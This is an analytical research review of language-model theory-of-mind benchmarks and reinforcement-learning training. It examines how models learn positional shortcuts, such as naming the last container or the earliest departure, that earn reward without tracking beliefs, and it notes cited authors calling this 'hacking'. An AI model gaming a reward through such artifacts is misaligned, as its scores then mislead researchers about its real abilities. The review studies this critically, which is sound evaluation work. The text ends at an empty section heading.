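The same construction suggests an opposite rule for the belief questions, although Zhong and colleagues don't list it. When the question is what Kailey believes, Kim and colleagues count "Kailey does not know the breed" as correct because it is based on what she heard. Choosing the option in which the character doesn't know should therefore work whenever there is one, but some questions don't have one. In another conversation, Gina misses Anna's account of how she stays motivated during hard workouts, and the correct option attributes a wrong guess about upbeat music to Gina.

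Kim and colleagues gave the incorrect options more words in common with the conversation than the correct ones, so that a model that simply matched words would do badly. This works against an untrained model that tends to match words, but a model in training can learn to prefer the option with fewer words in common. Mutual information is equally high whether the correct option has more overlap or less, because it measures how well the overlap predicts the answer and not in which direction.

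The name rule concerns what people know. The short version of a FANToM conversation covers only the part in which a character leaves and comes back. The rule gives "yes" for everyone who speaks in it, including that character. In the conversation about the dog, the rule is right about Linda, David and Sally, who heard the breed, and wrong about Kailey, who was getting coffee. Only Kailey's case tests theory of mind, because she is the only one whose knowledge differs from the model's.

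How serious this is for FANToM depends on how many of the correct answers are "yes". In each of the three conversations that Kim and colleagues print, only one character lacks the fact, so answering "yes" about everybody would be right for two-thirds to three-quarters of the characters. The audit's baseline is meant to account for this imbalance, but Zhong and colleagues report the 85% without the baseline for these questions, so it isn't clear that the name rule would beat it by 20 points.

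In ExploreToM, the two kinds of question are harder to separate. Sclar and colleagues list five types of question about rooms. Three are factual: where the object is now, where it was at the beginning, and where it was before some event. The other two are about where a person will search, and where one person thinks another will search. When a story has only one room, no character can be wrong about which room the object is in. That room is then the answer to all five questions, so even the second-order question needs no theory of mind.

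The last-container rule is the most damaging, because it answers many questions about what people believe but gets the false beliefs wrong. The rules' accuracy gives a rough upper limit on the number of false-belief questions. With the first-container rule added, the rules are right on 91% of the questions about places, of which the only-room rule contributes 56.8 points. That leaves about 34 points out of 42 for the container questions, or 81%. If the last container in the text is where the object really is, the last-container rule is wrong on every false-belief question, so these make up at most about 19% of the container questions and about 8% of all the questions about places. This is approximate, since some stories mention a container without moving the object into it. Once a model has learned these rules, GRPO can improve it only through this small group and a few questions about facts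 at intermediate points in the story.

### Why the adversarial search left easy answers

ExploreToM has this problem even though Sclar and colleagues designed it to avoid the simple patterns of earlier datasets. They separated the plot from the wording so that stylistic hints would not give answers away. They also added questions about any intermediate point in the story, whereas older datasets asked only about the beginning. They knew that most stories don't require theory of mind.

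In randomly generated stories where two to four people enter, leave and move an object, the correct answer differed from the real state of the world for only 5% to 9% of the questions, depending on the number of people and moves. A model that ignored the characters and reported the facts would therefore have been right at least 91% of the time. In most of these stories, no question had an answer that depended on which person it was about.

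Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which person it is about. Slightly under half of the questions were interesting in the stories their search found, compared with 9% to 12% in random stories. This is a big improvement, but a search for a language model's mistakes can still pick stories whose questions a crude rule can answer.

In one of their examples, David and Sarah are in a study room when Sarah moves a prototype model to a metal filing cabinet. David leaves, then Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. David will search for it in the cabinet, and Sarah and Mark will search in the chest. GPT-4o was right about David and Mark but answered that Sarah would search in the cabinet, although she never left the room. The last-container rule is right about Sarah and Mark and wrong about David. Both get two of the three answers right, but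 the search counts the story as difficult because of GPT-4o's mistake about Sarah, which the rule doesn't make.

The pattern holds more widely. All three models that Sclar and colleagues used in the search did worse on the uninteresting questions than on the interesting ones:

| Model | Interesting questions | Uninteresting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
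| Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | 26% |

If everyone in a story would give the same answer about where an object is, that answer is normally its true location, because the person who moved it last would give it too. The last-container rule gets these questions right. A search for low scores can collect stories full of such questions because the models it targets are poor at tracking plain facts. Sclar and colleagues similarly suggest that better tracking of facts may be a prerequisite for theory of mind. In training, though, much of a story's difficulty can disappear once a model learns to name the last container.

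Llama's accuracy was only 2 percentage points lower on stories found by the search than on stories chosen by generating many and keeping the hardest. The search's stories also had 1.6 fewer actions on average, which left less room for the reversals and returns that would defeat a positional rule. A stricter version of the method could also require the search to find stories on which the known rules fail.

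### Intentions, beliefs and what a pass means

Zhong and colleagues conclude that belief questions, which a model can answer by tracking who saw what, are especially prone to shortcuts, while intention questions are less prone because they require reasoning beyond tracking. They classify Hi-ToM as a tracking dataset, ToMATO as an intention dataset and MMToM as both.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the answer to a question about location is usually a word in the story, so a rule can pick it out by its position. A character's reason for moving a rubber duck may not appear in the text, in which case a positional rule can't find it.

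The comparison doesn't establish this, however, because the datasets that passed differ from the others in several ways at once. OpenToM passed even though it has many first- and second-order questions about where a character thinks an object is, and ToMATO has whole categories on belief and knowledge. Both were carefully constructed. Xu and colleagues edited giveaway phrases out of OpenToM, and ToMATO's wrong options are hard to reject on wording because they are the same character's own thoughts. In the video datasets, part of the evidence is on screen, where a short program that reads text would presumably miss any pattern. A fairer test would compare belief and intention questions within one dataset, written by the same method and in the same answer format.

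Passing the audit means only that a language model, after seeing a small sample, proposed no rule that scored high enough. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find 80% of simple shortcuts, and acknowledge that others may remain. The audit could miss a rule that works only on a small group of questions, because the margin of 0.2 applies to the whole dataset. If the baseline is 50%, a rule that is perfect on a fifth of the questions and scores 50% on the rest gets 60% overall, 10 points below the threshold. The audit could also miss patterns too complicated to put into a sentence. A network with billions of parameters can combine many weak cues, and a language model listing rules in plain English is unlikely to propose such a combination.

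When a dataset fails the audit, a rule is available that answers its questions, but a model may not be using it. GPT-4o's scores suggest that it mostly isn't. Zhong and colleagues therefore don't fault the datasets as tests for models that haven't trained on them. They object to training on them, because a model then gets thousands of chances to discover what earns the reward. This objection applies to much of the research on reward training. Lu and colleagues trained and tested only on datasets that failed the audit, and Sarangi and Salam, in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, trained on combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, which all failed too.

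## Why trained models do better on more deeply nested beliefs

A model that works through a nested question one name at a time can make a mistake at each name, so its accuracy should fall as the question's order (the number of nested beliefs) rises. Models mostly follow this pattern before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM reverses it, and the trained models often do best on fourth-order questions, even if they never saw one in training.

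Sarangi and Salam measured the reversal in the most detail. They trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 900 Hi-ToM questions drawn from a different set of orders, and tested them all on orders one to four. The untrained model in the first row also reasoned step by step before answering.

| Orders in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
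| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

Nearly all of these percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 120, which implies a standard error of up to about 4.5 points. The difference between 73.3% and 77.5% could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 73.3% and 94.2% is much too large for that.

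The copies trained on a single order gave the strangest results. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut first-order accuracy to 35.0%, about 31 points below the untrained model, even though first-order questions, which ask what one person believes, look easier. Training on first-order questions alone raised second- and third-order accuracy by about 9 points each but lowered fourth-order accuracy to 27.5%. Training on the first two orders together brought fourth-order accuracy to 62.5%, but accuracy still fell as the order increased. Once the training mix included third-order questions, accuracy rose with the order instead.

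The reversal comes from training on Hi-ToM. Sarangi and Salam also trained models on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. All four models trained with Hi-ToM scored 11 to 21 points higher on its fourth-order questions than on its first-order ones. The three trained without it scored between 22% and 32% on the fourth-order questions, well below their first-order scores.

Sarangi and Salam argue that a model with a real theory of mind should do worse on deeper questions. They conclude that their model had exploited artifacts of Hi-ToM's templates that predict the answer better on deeper questions. They call this "hacking" but don't identify the artifacts. In the 2026 version of the study, they dropped that word from the abstract and described the learned behaviour as "likely a form of narrow overfitting".

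### Whose departure counts

Zhong and colleagues name a rule based on where the object is when the "outermost" character leaves, but they don't say which character that is. They report that the rule is right on 95% of Hi-ToM questions and on 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. Their own model's advantage on more deeply nested questions was smaller, with scores of 89.5% on the first two orders and over 95% on the third and fourth.

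Going by the first name in the question gave the wrong answer for the tomato story. Going by the last name gives the right answer there but the wrong one for the tangerine story. The tangerine question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The table uses each character's first exit because some of them come back.

| Where the object is when… | Tomato story | Tangerine story |
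|---|---|---|
| the first-named character leaves | red bucket (wrong) | blue pantry (right) |
| the last-named character leaves | red envelope (right) | blue crate (wrong) |
| the first of the named characters leaves | red envelope (right) | blue pantry (right) |
| the first of all five characters leaves | red envelope (right) | blue pantry (right) |

The third row is the earliest-departure rule. The last row is a cruder rule that ignores the names in the question, and it works better the more names there are.

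### Why extra names make the answer easier to guess

In the tomato story, Ella leaves first, while the tomato is in the red envelope. If we ignore Benjamin's message, the answer to any question that names Ella is the red envelope, because she and the other characters can't have shared knowledge of anything that happened after she left. She is in four of the ten possible pairs of characters and four of the five possible groups of four, so a model that always answered "red envelope" would get most of the fourth-order questions right without reading the names.

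The same reasoning gives a general formula, which is a derivation from the published description of Hi-ToM and not a measurement. He and colleagues draw the characters in each question at random from the five in the story. Suppose that a story has one chapter and no messages, and that a question of order k names k different characters. The chance that the first character to leave is among them is

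C(4, k − 1) / C(5, k) = k/5,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m people out of n. Always giving the location at the first departure is therefore right at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time for orders one to four.

These figures are minimums because characters often leave without moving the object. In a story printed by He and colleagues, Emma moves a pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, Charlotte and Benjamin leave without touching it, and Aiden and Isabella each move it before leaving. Ignoring messages again, "blue suitcase" is the correct answer to three of the five first-order questions, to questions about nine of the ten pairs of characters, and to questions about any group of three or four.

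How much this adds depends on how often characters move the object. In He and colleagues' pseudocode, a random true-or-false value decides whether each character leaves it alone. If both values are equally likely, and the jth person to leave is the first of the named characters to go, the object is still where it was at the first departure with probability (1/2)^(j − 1). For the fourth order, j can only be 1 or 2, so the rule's accuracy is

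0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.90.

For the first order, all five positions are equally likely, which gives

0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 0.39.

The figure is 61% for the second order and 78% for the third. The figures for the first three orders would be slightly higher if they allowed for someone moving the object back, as William does with the tomato.

We can also use the same assumptions to check the word "outermost". Answering with the location when the first-named character leaves is always right for first-order questions, but is right only 65%, 51% and 43% of the time at the second, third and fourth orders. Using the last-named character gives the same figures because the names are in random order. Both rules fall well short of the 99% that Zhong and colleagues report, whereas the earliest-departure rule is always right in stories of this kind.

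The full dataset is more complicated because it has extra chapters and messages, and characters can miss a chapter, as Chloe misses the second and third in the tangerine story. He and colleagues also don't say whether the random value is evenly balanced. They report that only 30.9% of second-order answers match the first-order answer for the same story, which is hard to reconcile with the derivation. In a one-chapter story without messages, the character in the first-order question leaves before the other one half the time, and the two answers must then agree, so at least half of the answers should match. Later chapters and messages would lower that share, but it isn't obvious that they would lower it to 30.9%.

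He and colleagues checked whether correct answers tend to appear in particular parts of the story. They found 28.7%, 27.2%, 18.8% and 25.3% of them in the four successive quarters, and concluded that this even spread eliminates the problem. But the check combines questions about all orders of belief. The total could look balanced even if answers to deep questions clustered at early departures and answers to factual questions clustered at the end.

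### Comparing the rules with the trained models

The next table sets the calculated accuracy of three rules beside the trained models that they resemble most.

| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Calculated:* first departure of anyone | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| *Measured:* trained on order 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| *Calculated:* departure of the first-named character | 100% | 65% | 51% | 43% |
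| *Measured:* trained on order 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| *Calculated:* earliest departure among those named | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Measured:* trained on orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model trained only on fourth-order questions scores within 9 points of the crudest rule at every order, as one would expect if it had learned to ignore the names. Ignoring them would have caused few errors in training, where the rule is right about nine times out of ten. It would also explain the collapse on first-order questions, where the name matters most. The match is only suggestive, because the test questions include chapters and messages, which the calculation leaves out.

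A model trained only on first-order questions never has to combine several people's knowledge. If it looked up one person's departure and ignored the other names, its accuracy would fall as the nesting got deeper, and it did. The drop is weaker evidence, since the untrained model's accuracy falls too.

The model trained on orders one to three can't be using the crudest rule. It scored 73.3% on first-order questions, nearly twice what that rule would give, so its answers must depend partly on who is in the question. The earliest-departure rule is a better candidate, but a model that applied it perfectly would score the same at every order, so the rise in accuracy at higher orders needs a separate explanation.

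Trained models may do better on deeper questions because those questions depend on less of the story. If a question names k of the five characters at random, the first of them to leave is on average number 6/(k + 1) in the order of departure. That average is 3 for a first-order question and 1.2 for a fourth-order one, which always includes at least one of the first two characters to leave. A model that tracked events without a shortcut, but became less reliable as they accumulated, would therefore make more mistakes on the shallow questions. Private messages add to the difference. Benjamin's message changes what Ella believes, but it can't affect a chain of three or more people, because at least one of them didn't hear it.

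This weakens Sarangi and Salam's argument, which assumes that real belief tracking must get harder with depth. That needn't be true of Hi-ToM. Accuracy that rises with depth could come from a shortcut or from imperfect tracking. The collapse after training on fourth-order questions alone is much better evidence that a model has learned a crude shortcut.

### Success on an order the model never saw

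In *TOM-RL*, the first version of their study, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented high scores on fourth-order questions as evidence of strong generalization, because the models had been trained only on questions up to the third order. Their best model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 built for long inputs, improved from 17.8% to 94.5% on 600 new fourth-order questions, compared with 84.5% on Hi-ToM as a whole. Even the half-billion-parameter model reached 85.8%, compared with 70.8% overall. Of the five models, only the standard 7-billion-parameter one did no better on the fourth order than on the whole dataset.

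Lu and colleagues were more cautious in the later version. Models they had trained without written reasoning did about as well on fourth-order beliefs, and the researchers suggested that templated stories might contain patterns that models could exploit.

The scores show a kind of generalization, because the models learned something from questions with up to three names that also works on questions with four. But a rule about the first departure works there just as well as belief tracking does, and the rule that ignores the names becomes more accurate there.

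*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how little extra tracking the added names require. It splits a question into its successive beginnings, which for the tomato question are what Gracie thinks, what Gracie thinks William thinks, and so on up to Ella. For each beginning, it finds the latest event that settles the answer. The number of different events is the question's effective order. Gracie's own move settles the first two beginnings, Mila's move settles the one that ends with Benjamin, and the tomato's starting place settles the last, so this fourth-order question has an effective order of 3.

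You and colleagues found that 26 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on a single event, 63 on two, 28 on three and 3 on four. In 85.0% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's final location or the answer to a shorter question that keeps only the first characters in the chain of beliefs. This share rises with depth, as the trained models' scores do, from 50.0% at the first order to 66.7% at the second and 79.2% at the third. A model couldn't necessarily reach this accuracy with a single rule, because it would still have to know which of the simpler answers to give.

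Re-sorting existing answers would be an easy way to learn more. Some fourth-order questions don't name the first person to leave, and in some of those, the next person moved the object before leaving. The crudest rule gets these wrong, while both belief tracking and the earliest-departure rule get them right. Under the assumptions above, they make up about 60 of the 600 fourth-order questions.

Different stories are needed to distinguish belief tracking from the earliest-departure rule. HopToM, a dataset by You and colleagues, has 1,000 demanding questions, in which every added name depends on a different event, and 800 control questions that allow simpler routes to the answer. Its plots include secret observation, deception and delayed news. Four leading general-purpose models, answering directly, averaged 73.5% on the demanding first-order questions and 20.0% on the demanding fourth-order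 ones, so accuracy again falls with deeper nesting, as it usually does. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories got 41.7% of the fourth-order control questions right but only 6.7% of the demanding ones.

If a model trained on Hi-ToM had learned to track beliefs, it should improve on HopToM's demanding questions and not just on the controls. But a model that tends to name early locations could also improve on the demanding questions, because HopToM is biased towards early events. Each name added to a demanding question depends on something that happened earlier in the story, and You and colleagues suspect that this is why two of the models did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth.

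The earliest-departure rule can also give the right answer when the effective order is high. If the tomato moved between each departure and the next, and the question named William, Gracie, Benjamin and Ella in that order, each name would depend on a different event, but the answer would still be where the tomato was when Ella left. The most informative stories would include characters who come back or watch unseen, and would keep Hi-ToM's wording so that a failure couldn't be due to an unfamiliar style.

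## Training with written reasoning compared with training on answers alone

A model can answer most of the questions in Hi-ToM and ExploreToM with simple rules, so it might score well without writing any reasoning. If fine-tuning on answers alone works as well as reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the benchmark doesn't require written reasoning, at least from a model of that size. The model may still be tracking beliefs without writing them down.

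If the model that reasons scores higher, the cause is unclear, because it both writes before answering and learns from rewards on its own attempts, while the answer-only model learns from the answer key. A third model that learns from rewards but answers immediately is needed to separate these effects. Lu and colleagues compared only two kinds of model, one trained with rewards to reason and one fine-tuned on answers alone, and found no advantage for reasoning. Zhong and colleagues trained all three kinds, mostly on other datasets, and found a clear advantage for reasoning.

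### Equal scores on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM

The first version of the study by Lu and colleagues was titled *TOM-RL: Reinforcement Learning Unlocks Theory of Mind in Small LLMs*. It compared reward-trained models with untrained ones. The trained models scored 31 to 44 percentage points higher on Hi-ToM. The researchers then trained the same five models on answers alone, using the same questions. They also retitled the paper to ask whether theory-of-mind benchmarks need explicit human-like reasoning.

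The table gives accuracy in per cent. "7B-1M" is the 7-billion-parameter model built for long inputs.

| Model | Hi-ToM: reward | Hi-ToM: answers only | Fourth order: reward | Fourth order: answers only | Raw ExploreToM: reward | Raw ExploreToM: answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 70.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| 1.5B | 79.2 | 80.5 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| 3B | 81.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
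| 7B | 83.3 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.0 |
| 7B-1M | 84.5 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 95.1 |

Answer-only training is ahead in 12 of the 15 comparisons, by about 3 points on average over all 15. That isn't enough to call it the better method, because scores vary a lot from one training run to another. When Lu and colleagues trained the 7B-1M model on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 answers, its Hi-ToM accuracy went from 80.5% to 68.0% and then to 86.5%. More data shouldn't make a model 12 points worse, so most of that dip is probably instability, and a 2-point difference between methods means little in comparison. Still, the reward-trained models aren't clearly ahead in any of the comparisons, as they should be if written reasoning were important for these questions.

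The answer-only models also did better on fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, at every size. So the reversal described in the previous section doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or written reasoning. Doing well on ExploreToM also takes very little data. The half-billion-parameter model reached 92.9% on the raw stories after training on 800 answers.

The comparison is most informative for the two 7-billion-parameter models, because they still wrote full reasoning traces after reward training. Doing so did not improve their results on Hi-ToM. In the smaller models, reward training led to reasoning collapse, in which traces shrink to a few uninformative words while accuracy rises. For those models, the comparison was therefore largely between two ways of training a model to answer with little or no written reasoning.

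### The cost to mathematics

The two methods differ much more in how they affect the model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues tested mathematics on 1,319 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Reward training lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points in the two smallest models and by about half a point or less in the others. After answer-only training, accuracy was close to zero.

Accuracy on word problems probably fell more because the models had learned to answer immediately than because they had lost the ability to do arithmetic. Thousands of examples had taught them to reply with the name of a container, but a word problem usually takes several intermediate steps. If this explanation is right, making the model write out the first step or two should restore much of its accuracy.

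Answer-only training doesn't always do this much damage. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions and answers, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, fell only from 69% to 67%. Their learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was one-tenth of the one Lu and colleagues used for answer-only training. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model that has stopped writing out its working can still do well on it. The damage Lu and colleagues found is a reason to be careful with answer-only training, but it may depend on their settings.

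### OpenToM and ToMATO

Zhong and colleagues chose datasets that had passed their audit for shortcuts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 2,800 OpenToM questions and, separately, a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 ToMATO questions. They report averages over three runs. To train with rewards but without reasoning, they told the model to answer directly and dropped the reward for format.

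The OpenToM results, in per cent, break down as follows.

| Question | Untrained | Answers only | Reward, no reasoning | Reward, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object where it started? First order | 49 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Is the object where it started? Second order | 51 | 85 | 84 | 91 |
| Exactly where is it? First order | 48 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Exactly where is it? Second order | 33 | 68 | 71 | 85 |
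| Consequences, first order | 55 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Consequences, second order | 53 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Attitude | 36 | 65 | 36 | 76 |
| Average | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |

Models trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning score 6 points higher than models trained on answers alone. About three-quarters of the gain comes from second-order belief questions and the rest from attitude questions. Both methods average 95% on first-order belief questions.

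Zhong and colleagues write that reasoning helps more with states of mind such as attitudes than with tracking questions such as location. But the largest gain in their results is 17 points on second-order questions about exactly where an object is, which are tracking questions, compared with 11 points on attitude questions. The average gain for location looks small only when it includes first-order questions, where there was almost no room to improve. The scores are whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 questions of each type. With so few questions, the 11-point difference could be due to chance, though the 17-point difference is much less likely to be.

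On ToMATO, reward training with reasoning scored 90.0%, compared with 87.9% for answer-only training and 87.1% for reward training without reasoning. Reward training with reasoning beat answer-only training by 3.6 points on intentions, 3.3 on desires, 2.8 on knowledge and 1.3 on beliefs, but was 1.2 points worse on emotions. On the two video datasets, the paper's text gives the average advantage of reasoning as 10.55 points, but the reported scores (82.2% and 74.75%) differ by only 7.45 points.

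These differences are real but small compared with the gains from answer-only training. On OpenToM, answer-only training raised accuracy by 36.7 points, and reward training with written reasoning raised it by 42.7. On ToMATO, the gains were 20.4 and 22.5 points. Answer-only training therefore achieved 86% (OpenToM) and 91% (ToMATO) of the gain from training with written reasoning.

Both methods probably teach the model, in part, how to use the dataset's labels. The untrained model was at chance on the two-choice question of whether a character thinks an object is still where it started, and answer-only training raised its score to 99% for first-order beliefs. Written reasoning alone did little for the untrained model. SimToM, a prompting method that has the model rewrite the story from one character's point of view before answering, brought its average only to 49.7%.

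### Why reward training without reasoning does badly

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from combining reasoning with reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning without reasoning was 10.4 points worse on OpenToM and 2.9 points worse on ToMATO. But a model that answers without reasoning first is at a disadvantage in training regardless of whether a question needs reasoning.

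GRPO learns from a question only if some of the responses in a group are right and others are wrong. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, a group of eight contains both kinds with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If each response has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that eight responses include both right and wrong answers is 99% when p is one-half, 34% when p is 1 in 20 and 8% when p is 1 in 100. A model that answers at once tends to give the same answer each time. If that answer is wrong, all eight responses are wrong and the model learns nothing. Writing a reasoning trace first adds variety, because different traces can lead to different answers. Answer-only fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it shows the model the right answer whether or not the model would have found it.

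The attitude scores fit this account. Reward training without reasoning left the model at 36%, where it began, whereas answer-only training raised it to 65%. Both models answer without written reasoning, so its absence can't explain the first model's failure. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model had the same problem more widely, averaging 60.1% after reward training without reasoning and 77.4% after answer-only training. On second-order questions about whether the object had moved, it stayed at chance level, 50%.

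At 7 billion parameters, with the attitude questions left out, accuracy on the other six OpenToM question types averages 86.2% for answer-only training, 85.8% for reward training without reasoning and 91.3% for reward training with reasoning. Leaving the emotion questions out of ToMATO gives 87.6%, 87.6% and 90.3%. This pattern suggests that the two methods without written reasoning reach about the same accuracy when both manage to learn, though it deserves little weight because the categories were removed after seeing the results. The lead over answer-only training is therefore a fairer measure of what written reasoning adds, and it is 6 points on OpenToM and 2 on ToMATO.

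### The controlled run on ExploreToM

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on ExploreToM, which had failed their audit, to test whether their datasets explained the disagreement with Lu and colleagues. They trained models of two sizes with each method and tested them on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, which was not in the training data.

| Method | ExploreToM, 3B | ExploreToM, 7B | Hi-ToM, 3B | Hi-ToM, 7B |
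|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.5% | 62.0% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| Answers only | 96.4% | 95.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Reward, with reasoning | 93.2% | 94.3% | 31.3% | 35.3% |
| Reward, no reasoning | 95.8% | 96.1% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

At 7 billion parameters, the three methods are best treated as tied, since only 1.8 points separate the best from the worst. Their order is the reverse of the order on OpenToM. At 3 billion parameters, reasoning again ranks last, but the other two methods swap places.

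The larger model also has no advantage here, although on OpenToM it was about 6 points ahead under both answer-only training and reward training with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a simple rule takes little capacity to learn. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After reward training, their half-billion-parameter model scored higher on raw ExploreToM stories than either of their 7-billion-parameter models.

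The fall on Hi-ToM is the more serious finding. All three methods made the models worse at a similar task, by 8 to 10 points at 7 billion parameters and 6 to 7 at 3 billion. Sarangi and Salam independently found a similar fall when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 900 questions about infilled ExploreToM stories. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44.4% to 37.1%, even though they had chosen the questions so that 70% required theory of mind.

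Sarangi and Salam's model lost 12 points on fourth-order questions and between 4 and 7 on each of the other orders. A model that had learned to name the last container would show this pattern, because that answer is often wrong on Hi-ToM's deeper questions. The correct answer to those is usually where the object was when somebody left early on. With about 120 questions at each order, the difference is only suggestive.

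Training on ExploreToM can also have the opposite effect. The Llama model that Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned on 79,700 answers improved on Hi-ToM from 30% to 59%. They generated their own stories, balanced the number of questions across story types and left out secret witnesses and distracted characters. When they tested on ToMi, they found that the benefit depended heavily on how many of the training stories required theory of mind. Their model also started at 30% rather than 44%, so it had more room to improve. The generator therefore doesn't always lead a model to learn bad rules, and the result depends on which of its stories the researchers use and probably on how many.

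### Does the choice of dataset explain the disagreement?

Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the conflict between their findings and those of Lu and colleagues to the choice of dataset. They say that Lu and colleagues' models quickly passed 90%. The models did pass 90% on ExploreToM, but the best reward-trained model reached only 84.5% on Hi-ToM.

Their explanation has good support as far as ExploreToM is concerned, because the two groups got nearly the same results there with very different settings. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Lu and colleagues report 93.4% with reward training and 95.8% with answers alone, and Zhong and colleagues report 93.2% and 96.4%. The learning rates could hardly have been less alike:

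| Study | Reward training | Answer-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |

Lu and colleagues made each adjustment to the model 20 times larger in answer-only training than in reward training, while Zhong and colleagues made it 20 times smaller. The two groups still agreed about which method did better on ExploreToM, which suggests that the size of the adjustments did not decide the result.

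The same argument doesn't cover OpenToM and ToMATO, where only Zhong and colleagues ran the comparison. Their low learning rate for answer-only training was enough for ExploreToM and for first-order questions on OpenToM, but second-order questions are harder and might need a higher rate or more passes through the data. Reward training also used more computation. Both methods went through the questions twice, but in reward training the model wrote eight responses to each question on each pass. Running answer-only training on OpenToM for longer and at Lu and colleagues' learning rate would show how much of the 6-point gap remains.

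Besides their shortcuts, the datasets differ in answer format. A model can answer ExploreToM's place questions by copying a word from the story. With ToMATO's multiple-choice options and OpenToM's attitude labels, such as "positive" or "negative", it has to work out which answer fits, and this may be the step that written reasoning helps with. Zhong and colleagues could test this by turning the ExploreToM questions into multiple choice, or by asking for OpenToM's locations in free text.

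A more basic problem for their explanation is that written reasoning also made no difference on OpenToM's first-order questions, although that dataset passed the audit. The answer-only model already got 95% of those questions right, and 96% on ExploreToM. Written reasoning may help wherever a model that answers immediately still makes many mistakes, whether or not the dataset has shortcuts. That can't fully explain the results, because Lu and colleagues' answer-only models got 13% to 20% of Hi-ToM questions wrong and their reward-trained models did no better. Hi-ToM's regularities may be the reason, as Zhong and colleagues would expect, but Lu and colleagues also used a much lower learning rate for reward training, which could have limited those models' improvement.

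Neither group compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on good reasoning traces, so Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit on OpenToM requires reinforcement learning or whether any training that gets the model to reason well would produce it. They left the comparison out to avoid relying on traces from people or a stronger model, but one version of it needs only the answer key. Researchers could have the untrained model write several traces for each question, keep those that end in the right answer and fine-tune the model on them. If the resulting model matched the 89.1% on OpenToM, the benefit would be due to the written reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning.

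## What the reasoning traces show

Reading the trace a reward-trained model writes before it answers can show whether the model describes the characters' beliefs correctly, but not whether its answer depends on that description. The model could choose an answer first and then write an explanation to fit. Researchers have therefore graded traces, given them to other models and, outside theory of mind, edited them to see whether the answer changes.

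### Traces that shrink while accuracy rises

When DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for correct answers, the model's responses got longer as its accuracy improved. Lu and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to Hi-ToM questions became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models also wrote much less after training, while the 7-billion-parameter models wrote about as much as before.

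The reward doesn't depend on trace length, but a small model may still learn to write short traces because its long ones contain more mistakes. If long traces lead to wrong answers more often, GRPO makes them less probable. Low accuracy at the start can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B-1M model (the 7-billion-parameter one built for long inputs) also began at 40.7% on Hi-ToM and kept writing long traces.

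Besides model size, the two studies differed in training data and learning rate, and either could explain why Lu and colleagues' larger models kept writing out their reasoning. Zhong and colleagues trained a model, probably their default 7-billion-parameter one, on ExploreToM alone and report that it needed only a few tokens to reach an answer. Lu and colleagues trained their larger models mostly on Hi-ToM questions, which a model can't answer by naming the last container, and used a learning rate one-fortieth as high.

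*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026), which studied models of up to 14 billion parameters, also reports short traces. After reward training, free-form traces averaged 52.1 tokens, and 71.4 on Hi-ToM. A typical Hi-ToM story has about 26 lines, so a trace of that length can cover only a few of its events.

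### Four traces for one story

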